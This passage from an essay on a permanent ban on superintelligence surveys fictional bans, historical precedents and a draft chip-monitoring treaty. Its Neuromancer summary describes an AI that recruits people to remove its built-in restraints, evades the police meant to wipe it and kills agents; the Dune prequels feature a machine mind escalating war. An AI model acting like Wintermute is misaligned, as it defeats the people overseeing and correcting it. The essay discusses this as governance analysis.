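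They still had to decide which machines to destroy. The professor asked for everything invented in the previous 300 years and would have liked to add another 200. After years of argument over a type of mangle, a machine washerwomen used to press laundry, the parties agreed on 271 years, just enough to include the mangle. They also outlawed all new inventions.

A cut-off date is crude but easy to apply. An official needs to know only how old an invention is, whereas a regulator under the Sanders-Casar act would have to decide whether a system outperforms people in most domains. But the rule covers far too much. It banned clocks and laundry equipment along with anything that might one day have learned to think, and it halted technological progress across the country.

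The ban nearly failed at the start. Its opponents fought a civil war that is said to have killed half the population. The anti-machinists, who supported the ban, used every known improvement in weapons and invented several new ones. After winning, they wiped out the opposition, wrecked the complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and books.

Centuries later, the ban lasts mainly through indifference. The law treats an inventor as though he had typhus, which is serious because illness is a crime in Erewhon. But nobody has broken the law for so long that the authorities can be lenient. When a magistrate finds the traveler's watch, he looks at it with hatred, confiscates it and adds it to a museum case. The traveler goes to prison for a few months and then receives a pension, partly because officials admire his fair hair.

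By then the Erewhonians have recovered much of the knowledge that their ancestors burned. About two hundred years before the traveler arrives, after the anger over machines had faded, scholars began collecting fragments of them as antiquities and writing treatises on what they did. The Erewhonians could presumably build machines again, but Butler's ban survives because they don't want to and because the mountains keep out anyone who does. At the end of the novel the traveler, back in England, tries to raise money for an armed steamship to carry Erewhonians off to work on plantations in Queensland, a plan that a country without steam power would have trouble stopping.

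### What the Butlerian Jihad forbade

The best-known fictional ban is in Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) and its five sequels. The first novel takes place more than ten thousand years after the Butlerian Jihad, which Herbert's glossary defines as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots". The crusade lasted 93 years, and its chief commandment was "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." Herbert may have named the crusade after Samuel Butler, according to Neo Encyclopedia Wiki, a fan reference site that reproduces the glossary entry.

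Herbert says very little about how it began. Early in *Dune*, an old woman named Mohiam tells Paul Atreides, the 15-year-old heir of a noble family, that people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope that this would set them free, but it only allowed other people with machines to enslave them. In *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), Paul's son, the emperor Leto II, adds that the rebels were attacking a machine-like attitude as much as the machines.

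In the prequels that Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson began publishing after Herbert's death, the enemy is instead the machines themselves, under a computer mind called Omnius. According to the Dune Wiki's *The Butlerian Jihad*, the war started because Omnius considered its centuries-old stand-off with the free humans inefficient and decided to escalate it.

This changes the purpose of the ban. If the danger is that a machine will seize power, engineers could in principle remove it by building one that reliably obeys. In Herbert's own version, obedience does not help because the danger comes from the machine's owner. A proof that superintelligence could be controlled might therefore satisfy the rebels in the prequels, but it would not address the complaint in the original novels.

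The commandment also restricts only machines that judge for themselves, and allows very destructive ones that don't. Herbert's characters have starships, personal force shields, flapping-wing aircraft and nuclear weapons. When an enemy tries to kill Paul with a hunter-seeker, a small floating needle, a human operator has to steer it from a hiding place inside the house because the weapon can't find its own target. Mohiam thinks the scripture should instead have forbidden machines that "counterfeit" a human mind, a wording that might permit a machine that reasons in a wholly inhuman way.

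### Why the ban lasts

After the Jihad in Herbert's *Dune*, delegates from the main religions put together a shared scripture, the Orange Catholic Bible, which includes the commandment against thinking machines. Paul can recite the commandment from memory. His family is at war with another noble house and could badly use a computer, yet nobody in the novel proposes building one. Herbert never describes inspectors or a licensing office.

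Religion is only part of the explanation. People who give up computers still need to calculate, travel and plan, and Herbert gave that work to specially trained humans. Mohiam says the revolt took away a crutch and forced human minds to develop.

Mentats are human computers whom noble families employ as strategists and accountants. They reason quickly and remember enormous amounts, but they can be badly wrong. Thufir Hawat, the Atreides' Mentat, looks for a traitor in the household and settles on Paul's mother, when the traitor is the family doctor. Mentats can also reproduce the danger that the Jihad was supposed to end. The rival Harkonnen family ordered a "twisted" Mentat from a people called the Tleilaxu. He has no scruples and serves his owner as faithfully as a machine would.

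The Spacing Guild's navigators guide starships in place of computers. They take large doses of a drug called spice, which lets them see enough of the future to choose a safe path. The Bene Gesserit, an order of women to which Mohiam belongs, trains its members in bodily control and political judgment. For about ninety generations it has also arranged marriages and pregnancies to breed a man with greater foresight than any navigator. This is an ugly way to develop human talent, because it treats the order's own members as breeding stock.

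Much of this depends on spice, and no known drug does anything comparable, so *Dune* isn't evidence that people could replace advanced computers by training harder. A society that gave up only superintelligence could keep ordinary computers and wouldn't need Mentats. Herbert's substitutes are more relevant to a total ban on computing.

His account of who gains from the ban applies more widely. The Guild has a monopoly on travel between the stars, which a machine that could navigate would end. Mentats would lose their positions if noble families could buy computers. Above them, an emperor and the great noble families rule a rigid class system. None of these groups started the Jihad, but all of them benefit from it. A real ban might also acquire defenders who benefit from it, such as members of professions that superintelligence would replace. They could help the ban last for generations after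 people had stopped worrying about the original danger. But they might also defend it after the danger had passed, which would leave people outside those professions worse off.

The substitutes are vulnerable because they depend on spice, which comes from only one planet, Arrakis. At the end of the first novel, Paul threatens to destroy the supply. The Guild can't operate without spice, so it sides with him, and the emperor has to give up his throne. The ban on thinking machines survives the change of ruler. Herbert evidently thought that a taboo could outlast the government that benefits from it.

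### Ix, and the fear of standing still

In the glossary, Herbert mentions that Ix and Richese, two planets that specialize in machinery, escaped the more severe effects of the Jihad. He never fully explains the exemption, but the later novels show that it continues because Ixian devices are useful and powerful people buy them.

Leto II is the best example. He rules for some 3,500 years, claims to be a god and could presumably destroy Ix, yet he dictates his private journals to an Ixian machine that records his thoughts. Meanwhile, the Ixians are working on a device to replace the Guild's navigators. In *Heretics of Dune* (1984), set about fifteen centuries after Leto's death, they are selling it, and the Guild has lost its monopoly. No one formally repealed the commandment, but Ix kept making machines that customers could persuade themselves were still allowed.

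That is probably the most realistic gap in the series' ban. A ban on machines like a human mind has no sharp boundary, so someone has to decide each new case, and in the series the people who decide also buy the machines. Modern governments would be in a similar position if they banned superintelligence while buying the most capable permitted AI for their armies or tax offices.

Herbert also worried about civilizations that stay stable for too long. Near the end of *Dune*, Paul reflects that the Guild's navigators always chose the safe course, which led them steadily into stagnation. In *God Emperor of Dune* the danger is extinction. Leto can see possible futures, and humanity dies out in many of them. He shows one to a young rebel named Siona, who sees machines hunting the last people while they hide in burrows.

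His remedy, which he calls the Golden Path, is to make stagnation unbearable. He keeps people at home under strict control for thousands of years, so that after his death they will scatter across the universe and never again submit to a single ruler. He also breeds people like Siona, whom no one can find by seeing the future. With humanity so widely spread and partly hidden, no single enemy can reach everyone.

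The story gives some support to the argument against giving up technology. Everyone in the old empire depended on one drug and one transport company, and a society that stops changing might well leave such weaknesses in place. But the story supports dispersal much more directly than it supports thinking machines, because people could settle distant planets and still refuse to build them. Machines do the killing in Siona's vision, so Leto's fear is partly that the ban will fail. In the novel, he knows that stagnation would be fatal because he has foreseen it, but everyone else has to take the word of a tyrant who finds the prophecy convenient. A real government that made such a claim would need better evidence.

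### Police and secrets

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), companies may own artificial intelligences, but built-in restraints keep the machines from becoming smarter. The Turing police, an agency named after the computing pioneer Alan Turing, enforce this limit under international treaties. They are supposed to immediately wipe any AI that begins looking for ways to improve itself. Gibson's ban therefore covers the process of self-improvement, which is also one of the "precursor characteristics" that Casar wants to restrict.

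The ban fails because an AI called Wintermute works to defeat it. Wintermute can't remove its own restraints, so it recruits people who can. It finds a traumatized former soldier, gives him a new personality and has him assemble a team. One member is Case, a hacker who agrees to help in return for surgery on his damaged nervous system. When three Turing agents arrest Case, Wintermute takes control of nearby machines and kills them. A member of the family that owns Wintermute probably gave it the urge to break free when it was built.

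The Turing police had the legal powers they needed, but they learned about the plot late, and by then their suspect was cleverer than they were. Police who chase human smugglers can tolerate some failures, but not when one escape is enough to end the ban. That would also be the case with superintelligence if Yampolskiy is right that nobody could control it. Gibson leaves open whether the escape was a disaster. Wintermute merges with a second AI into something far greater, and ordinary life goes on much as before.

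Dath ilan, an imaginary world created by Eliezer Yudkowsky, relies on secrecy instead of police to enforce its ban. Yudkowsky introduced it in a 2014 April Fools' Day post and later developed it in *Project Lawful*, a long online serial written with a co-author. Dath ilan's leaders have deliberately slowed the development of computing and kept the reason from nearly everyone. They have also sealed away the world's earlier history so that nobody can work out the danger by studying how technology progressed. A small order called the Keepers knows the truth, and a hidden group of researchers is trying to learn how to build a superintelligence safely, so the ban is conditional.

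Every ambitious government can learn from an open ban that superintelligence may be possible and is worth having. Dath ilan hides the reason its computing is slow, so a curious engineer there might never think of superintelligence. But citizens who don't know the reason can't judge whether the sacrifice is worthwhile, or correct any mistakes the Keepers make. The secret is also hard to keep, because a large hole in the historical record is bound to make clever people wonder what was removed.

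Yudkowsky gave dath ilan an unusually intelligent and cooperative population, so its success is weak evidence of how ordinary governments would manage. Earth also can no longer keep the idea of superhuman machines secret, because Butler published the basic idea in a newspaper in 1863 and AI companies now advertise superintelligence as a goal.

### "Butlerian jihad" as a political label

Herbert's phrase has become a slogan. In 2021, Hoel used it for a taboo that he hoped people would adopt peacefully. In May 2026, responding to an attack the month before, McBryde and Syndekit (2026) described it in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun* as "a kind of political vocabulary", though they feared that it would lead to paranoia and violence.

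On April 10, 2026, an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, with attempting to kill Altman. Reporters for The Free Press had come across Moreno-Gama months earlier on a chat server called Stop AI, where he posted as "Butlerian Jihadist".

Two campaign groups, Pause AI and Stop AI, condemned the attack and said he had never been a member of either (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). But he had joined Pause AI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there, according to the group's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). None explicitly called for violence, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), though the group said one had been flagged as "ambiguous".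 Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told reporters that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate.

The slogan fits these groups poorly, because they are asking for laws and a treaty, and Herbert's Jihad was a holy war that lasted 93 years.

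## Has any society given up a powerful technology for good?

The first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, took effect in 1975, so it is too early to know whether it or any later ban is permanent. Bans have lasted much longer in fiction. The people of Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* did without machines for centuries, and the ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* lasted ten thousand years.

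The precedents can still show what sort of technology people have managed to do without. Five features would make a permanent ban on superintelligence difficult: it would have to cover every country, give up great economic value, give up great military value, and last indefinitely, and violations might be hard to detect. The more of these features a precedent shares, the more relevant it is to AI.

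### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

People often cite Japan as an example of a real ban that lasted centuries. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, described how the Japanese took up firearms after 1543. Their gunsmiths improved the matchlock musket, and by 1575 guns had beaten swords in battle. In Perrin's account, the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and went back to the sword for more than two hundred years, until American warships arrived under Commodore Matthew Perry. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

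Since the 1980s, Japanese historians have rejected the story that Japan gave up guns. Enomoto (2018) collected their findings in an article called *Giving Up the Gun*. The ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered peasants to hand over their weapons in 1588, but his officials mainly wanted to stop them carrying swords, which marked a man as a warrior. Peasants kept guns to protect their crops from boar and deer. In 1687 the peasants of one feudal domain, Matsumoto, owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors owned 200. After a rebellion in 1637–38, another lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor gave them back in 1639. Samurai Archives, a history wiki, cites estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation at a time.

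The Japanese restrained the use of guns against people. An ordinance of 1610 threatened death for everyone in a village whose people fought over land or water with guns, bows or spears. Lords and peasants also had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other, and protesters who brought guns to an uprising usually fired them only as signals. Villages decided who could be trusted with a gun, and one refused to let a man keep his for another year because his neighbors thought him selfish.

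Japan licensed guns, which makes its policy a better precedent for the charters in the Sanders-Casar act than for the act's permanent ban. Licensing worked tolerably well until the nineteenth century, when growing numbers of landless outlaws got hold of guns. Japan was also at peace during this period and had little contact with foreign armies. Once Western warships became a threat, its lords bought modern rifles and artillery within a few years.

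### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention is a real ban, and the Soviet Union broke it from the start.

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in November 1969. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to do the opposite, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016). Nixon gave up fairly little, because the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons a few months before his decision. The British draft banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014). The final treaty permanently bans developing,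 making and keeping biological weapons, but creates no body to check compliance.

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its germ weapons program. The program eventually ran 40 to 50 facilities, some of them through a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight factories were ready to start making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of receiving the order. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, put the total workforce at about 70,000, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

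Western governments suspected that the program existed, especially after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Good evidence came only in October 1989, when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain. Over the next two years, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close the program. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to end it, but left the same officers in charge. Talks on access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996. When Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and nobody outside Russia could say whether the program had ended.

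Inspections would probably have made the Soviet program harder to hide, but they might not have persuaded Soviet leaders to stop it. Soviet spies never found a secret American program after 1971, because there wasn't one, and the Soviet program continued. American agencies had used a double agent to spread false reports of a covert program, but Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concluded that the deception had not influenced the decision to cheat. A government with good reason to think its rival is complying may still choose to break the rules.

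The treaty has not ended biological weapons programs. In 2025 the US State Department assessed that North Korea had a national offensive biological weapons program, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) described the department's concerns about Russia, Iran and China. Still, no government openly claims a right to such weapons. Secrecy also makes them less useful, since a country can't easily threaten anyone with a weapon it denies having.

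The separate treaty on chemical weapons, in force since 1997, does have inspectors, and they have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile. Small amounts are harder to control. The *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, from Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, accuses Russia of repeatedly using the nerve agent Novichok, including in an attack in England that led to a woman's death in 2018.

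### Nuclear weapons

Governments have never come close to abolishing nuclear weapons, but most of the countries that could have built them haven't.

The boldest attempt to control nuclear weapons came in 1946, when the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working, and the Soviet Union, which had no bombs yet, refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes two lessons scholars have drawn from this. Leaders may briefly take radical proposals seriously when a transformative technology appears, and rivals are unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Other governments might make the same complaint about an AI ban that froze progress while American companies were ahead.

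The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, restricts nuclear weapons but doesn't ban them for everyone. Five countries kept their weapons and promised to work toward disarmament. The others promised never to acquire any, in return for help with civilian nuclear power, and agreed to let inspectors check their nuclear materials. The treaty originally had a 25-year term. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, though any of them can still leave on three months' notice.

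In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq, a member, ran a secret weapons program that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Alliances have probably done as much as inspections to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Germany, Japan and South Korea could do without them partly because the United States promised to defend them with its own. Under a ban on superintelligence, no country could make an equivalent offer, because none would be allowed to have the technology.

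South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. Its apartheid government secretly made six bombs and began a seventh. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ended the program, and technicians took the bombs apart, melted down the uranium and destroyed most of the design documents. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but de Klerk didn't tell the public about the bombs until 1993. International inspectors then confirmed that they were gone. The Cold War had been ending when he acted, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and the bombs had become a diplomatic burden. Some historians think he also didn't want a Black-majority government to inherit them. South Africa kept the uranium and many people who understood the work, so it has stayed unarmed for more than thirty years mainly by choice.

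Governments have also tried to restrict nuclear knowledge, which is closer to what Joy wanted. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government decides otherwise. Scher and colleagues cite this "born secret" rule, which is still in force, as a precedent for restricting research on AI algorithms. But Congress wanted to keep the bomb in American hands, not to eliminate it, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

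### Cloned and gene-edited children

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal's cell. Dozens of countries later outlawed the cloning of human babies. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly called for a ban on all human cloning, but its declaration isn't binding. Thirty-four countries voted against it, several because it also condemned cloning embryos for medical research. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a baby, though some states do.

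Nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child, even though Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. Demand is small and the medical risk is severe. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts.

Heritable gene editing means changing an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants will inherit. Parents have better reasons to want this than a clone, because it might spare a family an inherited disease. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese guidelines already prohibited this, but he had worked in secret, and a court later found that his team had forged ethics documents. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China then added the offense to its criminal law.

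The authorities caught He Jiankui only after the gene-edited children were born, and only because a journalist found his trial registration and he wanted credit for the work. Someone who didn't want to be famous might have escaped notice. His critics also disagreed about what the rules should be. In 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists, including two pioneers of the editing technique, called for a worldwide moratorium and suggested five years as a possible first term. Others wanted such editing to stay illegal even if it became safe.

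### Ozone-depleting chemicals

One of the most complete bans in history covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments phased out nearly all production, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Members restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and rich countries help poorer ones pay for the change.

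Manufacturers could sell substitutes, so people kept their refrigerators and companies such as DuPont kept their customers. That is very different from telling the same companies to close a line of business without a replacement.

The protocol has had one large known breach. Emissions of the chemical CFC-11 began rising after 2012, though reported production was close to zero. Scientists noticed because CFCs spread through the atmosphere, where instruments around the world measure them. They traced much of the increase to eastern China using data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, and emissions fell again within a few years of the discovery.

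### Surveys of technologies left unbuilt

Famous cases can mislead, because people remember treaties and weapons better than projects that somebody quietly dropped. Two research projects have looked more widely.

AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, has studied three of these cases. Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from the project in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*.

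One case is a form of geoengineering that would cool the planet by putting fine particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts roughly estimates that it could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, yet climate scientists and activists have largely prevented even small experiments. Another is nuclear power, where safety rules have raised the cost of building an American plant about tenfold, and Italy banned plants altogether. A third is deliberately infecting volunteers, which could have tested covid vaccines faster. Researchers ran no such trial until companies had tested several vaccines the ordinary way and regulators had approved them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* very roughly estimates that this delay led to the loss of at least $1 trillion and at least 100,000 lives.

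Korzekwa thinks that strong social norms, backed by rules that officials can enforce, explain much of this restraint. Regulators also have a reason to be cautious, since the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. And a technology that nobody deploys improves slowly, which makes it easier to keep rejecting. Scientists can have great influence early on, in either direction, and a taboo that depends on the opinion of a small profession can weaken quickly. Researchers avoided geoengineering until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric chemist, published a paper on it. Two years later the number of papers on geoengineering had risen more than twentyfold.

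Korzekwa admits that these examples are less impressive than the sums suggest. No oil company could have collected the trillions that a cooler planet would be worth, and a drug company might have earned little extra by finishing its vaccine a month early. He expected companies to capture AI's value more easily than that of geoengineering or nuclear power. He was surely right, since developers now sell millions of subscriptions to AI models.

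Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has compiled a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases. *Paths Untaken* (2022), his essay for the legal site Verfassungsblog, mentions weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet computer network that might have become an early internet. Governments started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because weapons that nobody built get little attention. People may also assume afterward that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

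Maas says many of his cases need further study, and some may turn out not to be real examples. His cases include Tokugawa Japan's supposed 250-year firearms ban and the decline of electric cars after the 1900s. He attributes that decline to gasoline cars seeming more masculine and better suited to touring. Weak batteries must also have mattered, and electric cars came back when batteries improved. A technology that people drop because it works badly may return once it works better.

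Neither project shows how often restraint succeeds, because neither includes a count of the tempting technologies that people went ahead and built. Maas doesn't claim that restraint on AI would be easy or even wise. He points out that a single institution often controlled earlier projects, and that those projects often had a long way to go before they produced anything useful or had anything to sell. AI companies, by contrast, can sell products at every stage.

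### Does any precedent have all five features?

| Case | Worldwide | Large economic value forgone | Large military value forgone | Hard to detect | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan, as Perrin told it | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Nearly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons under the treaty | No, nine countries have them | No | Yes | Partly | Since 1995 |
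| South Africa's bombs | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Human cloning | Partly | No | No | Partly | Mostly |
| Heritable gene editing | Partly | Perhaps later | No | Yes | In some countries |
| CFCs | Yes | No, substitutes were available | No | No | Yes |
| Geoengineering | In practice, without a ban | Yes, but hard for anyone to capture | No | No, at full scale | No formal rule |

None of these cases has all five features. Some of the ratings are debatable, particularly on military value, but several would have to change for any case to have all five. Biological weapons come closest, and that ban had the largest known violation. Only geoengineering clearly involved giving up great economic value, and no company had a profitable geoengineering business to lose.

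The table also leaves out how much failure a ban can tolerate. Nine nuclear-armed countries are far better than twenty-five, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty can count as a success. Korzekwa notes that earlier dangers mostly grew with the amount of a technology in use, whereas one powerful AI system might threaten the whole world. If so, a ban on superintelligence would fail if anyone built even one such system, and it would have to work better than the nuclear treaty has.

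### Is technology inevitable?

One reading of this history is that people give up technologies only when doing so is easy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong version of this view in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work, so they have a financial interest in the conclusion.

Barnett and colleagues argue that an invention arrives once the groundwork for it exists, no matter who makes it. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminum in 1886. In 1876, lawyers for two inventors filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and professional armies after more than ten thousand years apart. In their view, people can resist a technology when it has a good substitute, as nuclear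 power does in coal and gas. They concede that human cloning looks like a real exception, but a clone takes decades to grow up, so they think one generation of restraint proves little. They consider nuclear weapons the proper test because nothing else can replace them, and several countries built and kept them despite all efforts to prevent it.

The evidence from simultaneous invention is weaker than it looks. Hall and Héroult independently found the same cheaper way to make aluminum at about the same time, but both were free to look for it. Their example suggests that someone will soon find a feasible idea if enough people are looking, but it doesn't show that people will keep looking when they could go to prison for it. Barnett and colleagues' examples of failed controls have a similar weakness. British limits on exporting machinery and American limits on encryption were attempts by one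 country to keep control of a technology that already existed. No one has seriously enforced a worldwide ban on a decisive technology that nobody had yet built.

Showing that history could have gone differently also doesn't show that a particular invention is avoidable. *Are Technologies Inevitable* gives reasons to think that people explore only a small part of what is possible, and that a design with an early lead tends to keep it. But if several routes lead to superintelligence, an accident that closes one may only send researchers down another.

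The other reading is that restraint is common and inevitability is partly an excuse. A Cosmos Institute reply to Barnett and colleagues calls their view "technocalvinism", after the doctrine that God decides who is saved before they are born, because it leaves people blameless for whatever they build. Believing in inevitability can also help make it true, since a president who is sure that a rival will build superintelligence has little reason to negotiate. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes two historians who point out that it matters when influential people think technology drives history, even if it doesn't.

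Nuclear weapons can be used to argue either that societies can give up a powerful technology or that they do so only when it is easy. Dozens of governments have forgone these weapons, but there is no clear example of the whole world doing without a weapon that gives its owner a large, immediate advantage. A ban on superintelligence needs the whole world, so the second view is the better guide, though it rests on very few real attempts.

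Restraint might be easier with superintelligence than in any of these precedents. AI Impacts looks for cases where the harm would fall on other people, and a country that built nuclear weapons could expect to keep control of them. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, the country that built one would be among its victims, so governments would have a selfish reason to comply with a ban. But only governments that believe him would act on that reason, and President Trump, who wants to encourage superintelligence, evidently doesn't believe him.

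## What would a worldwide ban have to police?

Inspectors enforcing a worldwide ban would have to monitor what people need to build a superintelligence, because by the time one existed they would be too late. At present, that means large numbers of specialized computer chips and researchers who know how to use them.

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty for MIRI in November 2025 that sets out how this might work. It has fifteen articles, many adapted from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country, and at first would be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body under the council would set detailed standards, keep records and coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

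### Limits on training

Developers train a model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting its weights. Under the treaty, nobody could use more than 10^24 operations to train a model. A developer planning to use between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to report the project in advance, show inspectors the code and data, and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to agree in writing before training began. Anyone could use less than 10^22 without asking. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

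Existing models have a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations, and companies had published the weights of many of them. No treaty could recover the published copies, but large modifications take enough computation that inspectors might be able to prevent them.

The main limit is a tenth of the Sanders-Casar pause's threshold, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the limit to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. In his August talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared the present course to driving toward a cliff in fog, knowing only that the edge is getting closer.

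People could keep running the models they already have. Scher and colleagues thought this was safe in August 2025, when no existing model seemed able to speed up AI research by much. They warned that if someone trained a model that could, inspectors would also have to police its use, which is much harder than checking whether anyone is building a new one. Their assumption may already be out of date. In May 2026 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* that he thought Anthropic's Mythos model was at least as good as most of the world's experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. A treaty signed now might have to restrict some existing models from the first day.

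### Registering the chips

Chips are the main control point because training a leading model takes thousands of them, and that many are hard to hide. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Satellites can detect the site's heat, and the large transmission lines it needs are visible even in public satellite images.

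The treaty covers any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in declared facilities. Each country would register the location, type and number of its chips, update the register at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had overseen its destruction.

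The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. At a realistic speed, one H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues did the same calculation for other sizes and used the results to plan the order of the search.

| H100s at one site | Time to reach 10^22 operations | Time to reach 10^24 | Deadline for registering | How easy to find |
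|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours | Day 1 | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | About 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 | Getting difficult |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Year 2 | Difficult |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | Never | Not covered |

Occasional visits to the largest data centers would be useless, because a site with 100,000 chips could break the main limit in an afternoon. Small sites would take longer to break it, but inspectors may never find them. The treaty's text gives countries 120 days to locate and register everything, but the search plan in its appendix allows a more believable two years for the smallest groups of chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so even a government that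 wanted to comply might not know how many chips it had to declare.

New chips would be easier to track than old ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Scher estimated that about three factories make all the main processors, though he called the estimate speculative. Inspectors at those factories could follow each chip to a registered data center. But China is building its own supply chain, so the number of places to watch will probably grow.

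Under the treaty, a factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap total production to prevent a country from building up a stockpile and then leaving the treaty. Members could buy chips from one another fairly freely, but selling chip-making machines would need the whole council's agreement, because a machine can keep making chips for years after its owner withdraws. Taiwan would need a special arrangement. It isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants, and Scher and colleagues suggest doing the same for its chip factories.

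### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors would also have to find out whether a registered chip was running an old model, which would be legal, or training a new one. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, while chips that answer users' questions need far less exchange. If inspectors allowed only slow connections between groups of chips, the chips could still answer questions but would train very inefficiently. Inspectors could also ask the owner what work the chips had done and repeat a sample of it elsewhere to see whether the results matched. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

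Permanent monitoring of commercial plants is already routine in other industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector present. AI is harder to monitor because some of the largest users of computing are armies and intelligence agencies. The treaty gives foreign inspectors less access to sensitive sites, which are the ones a rival would most want to inspect.

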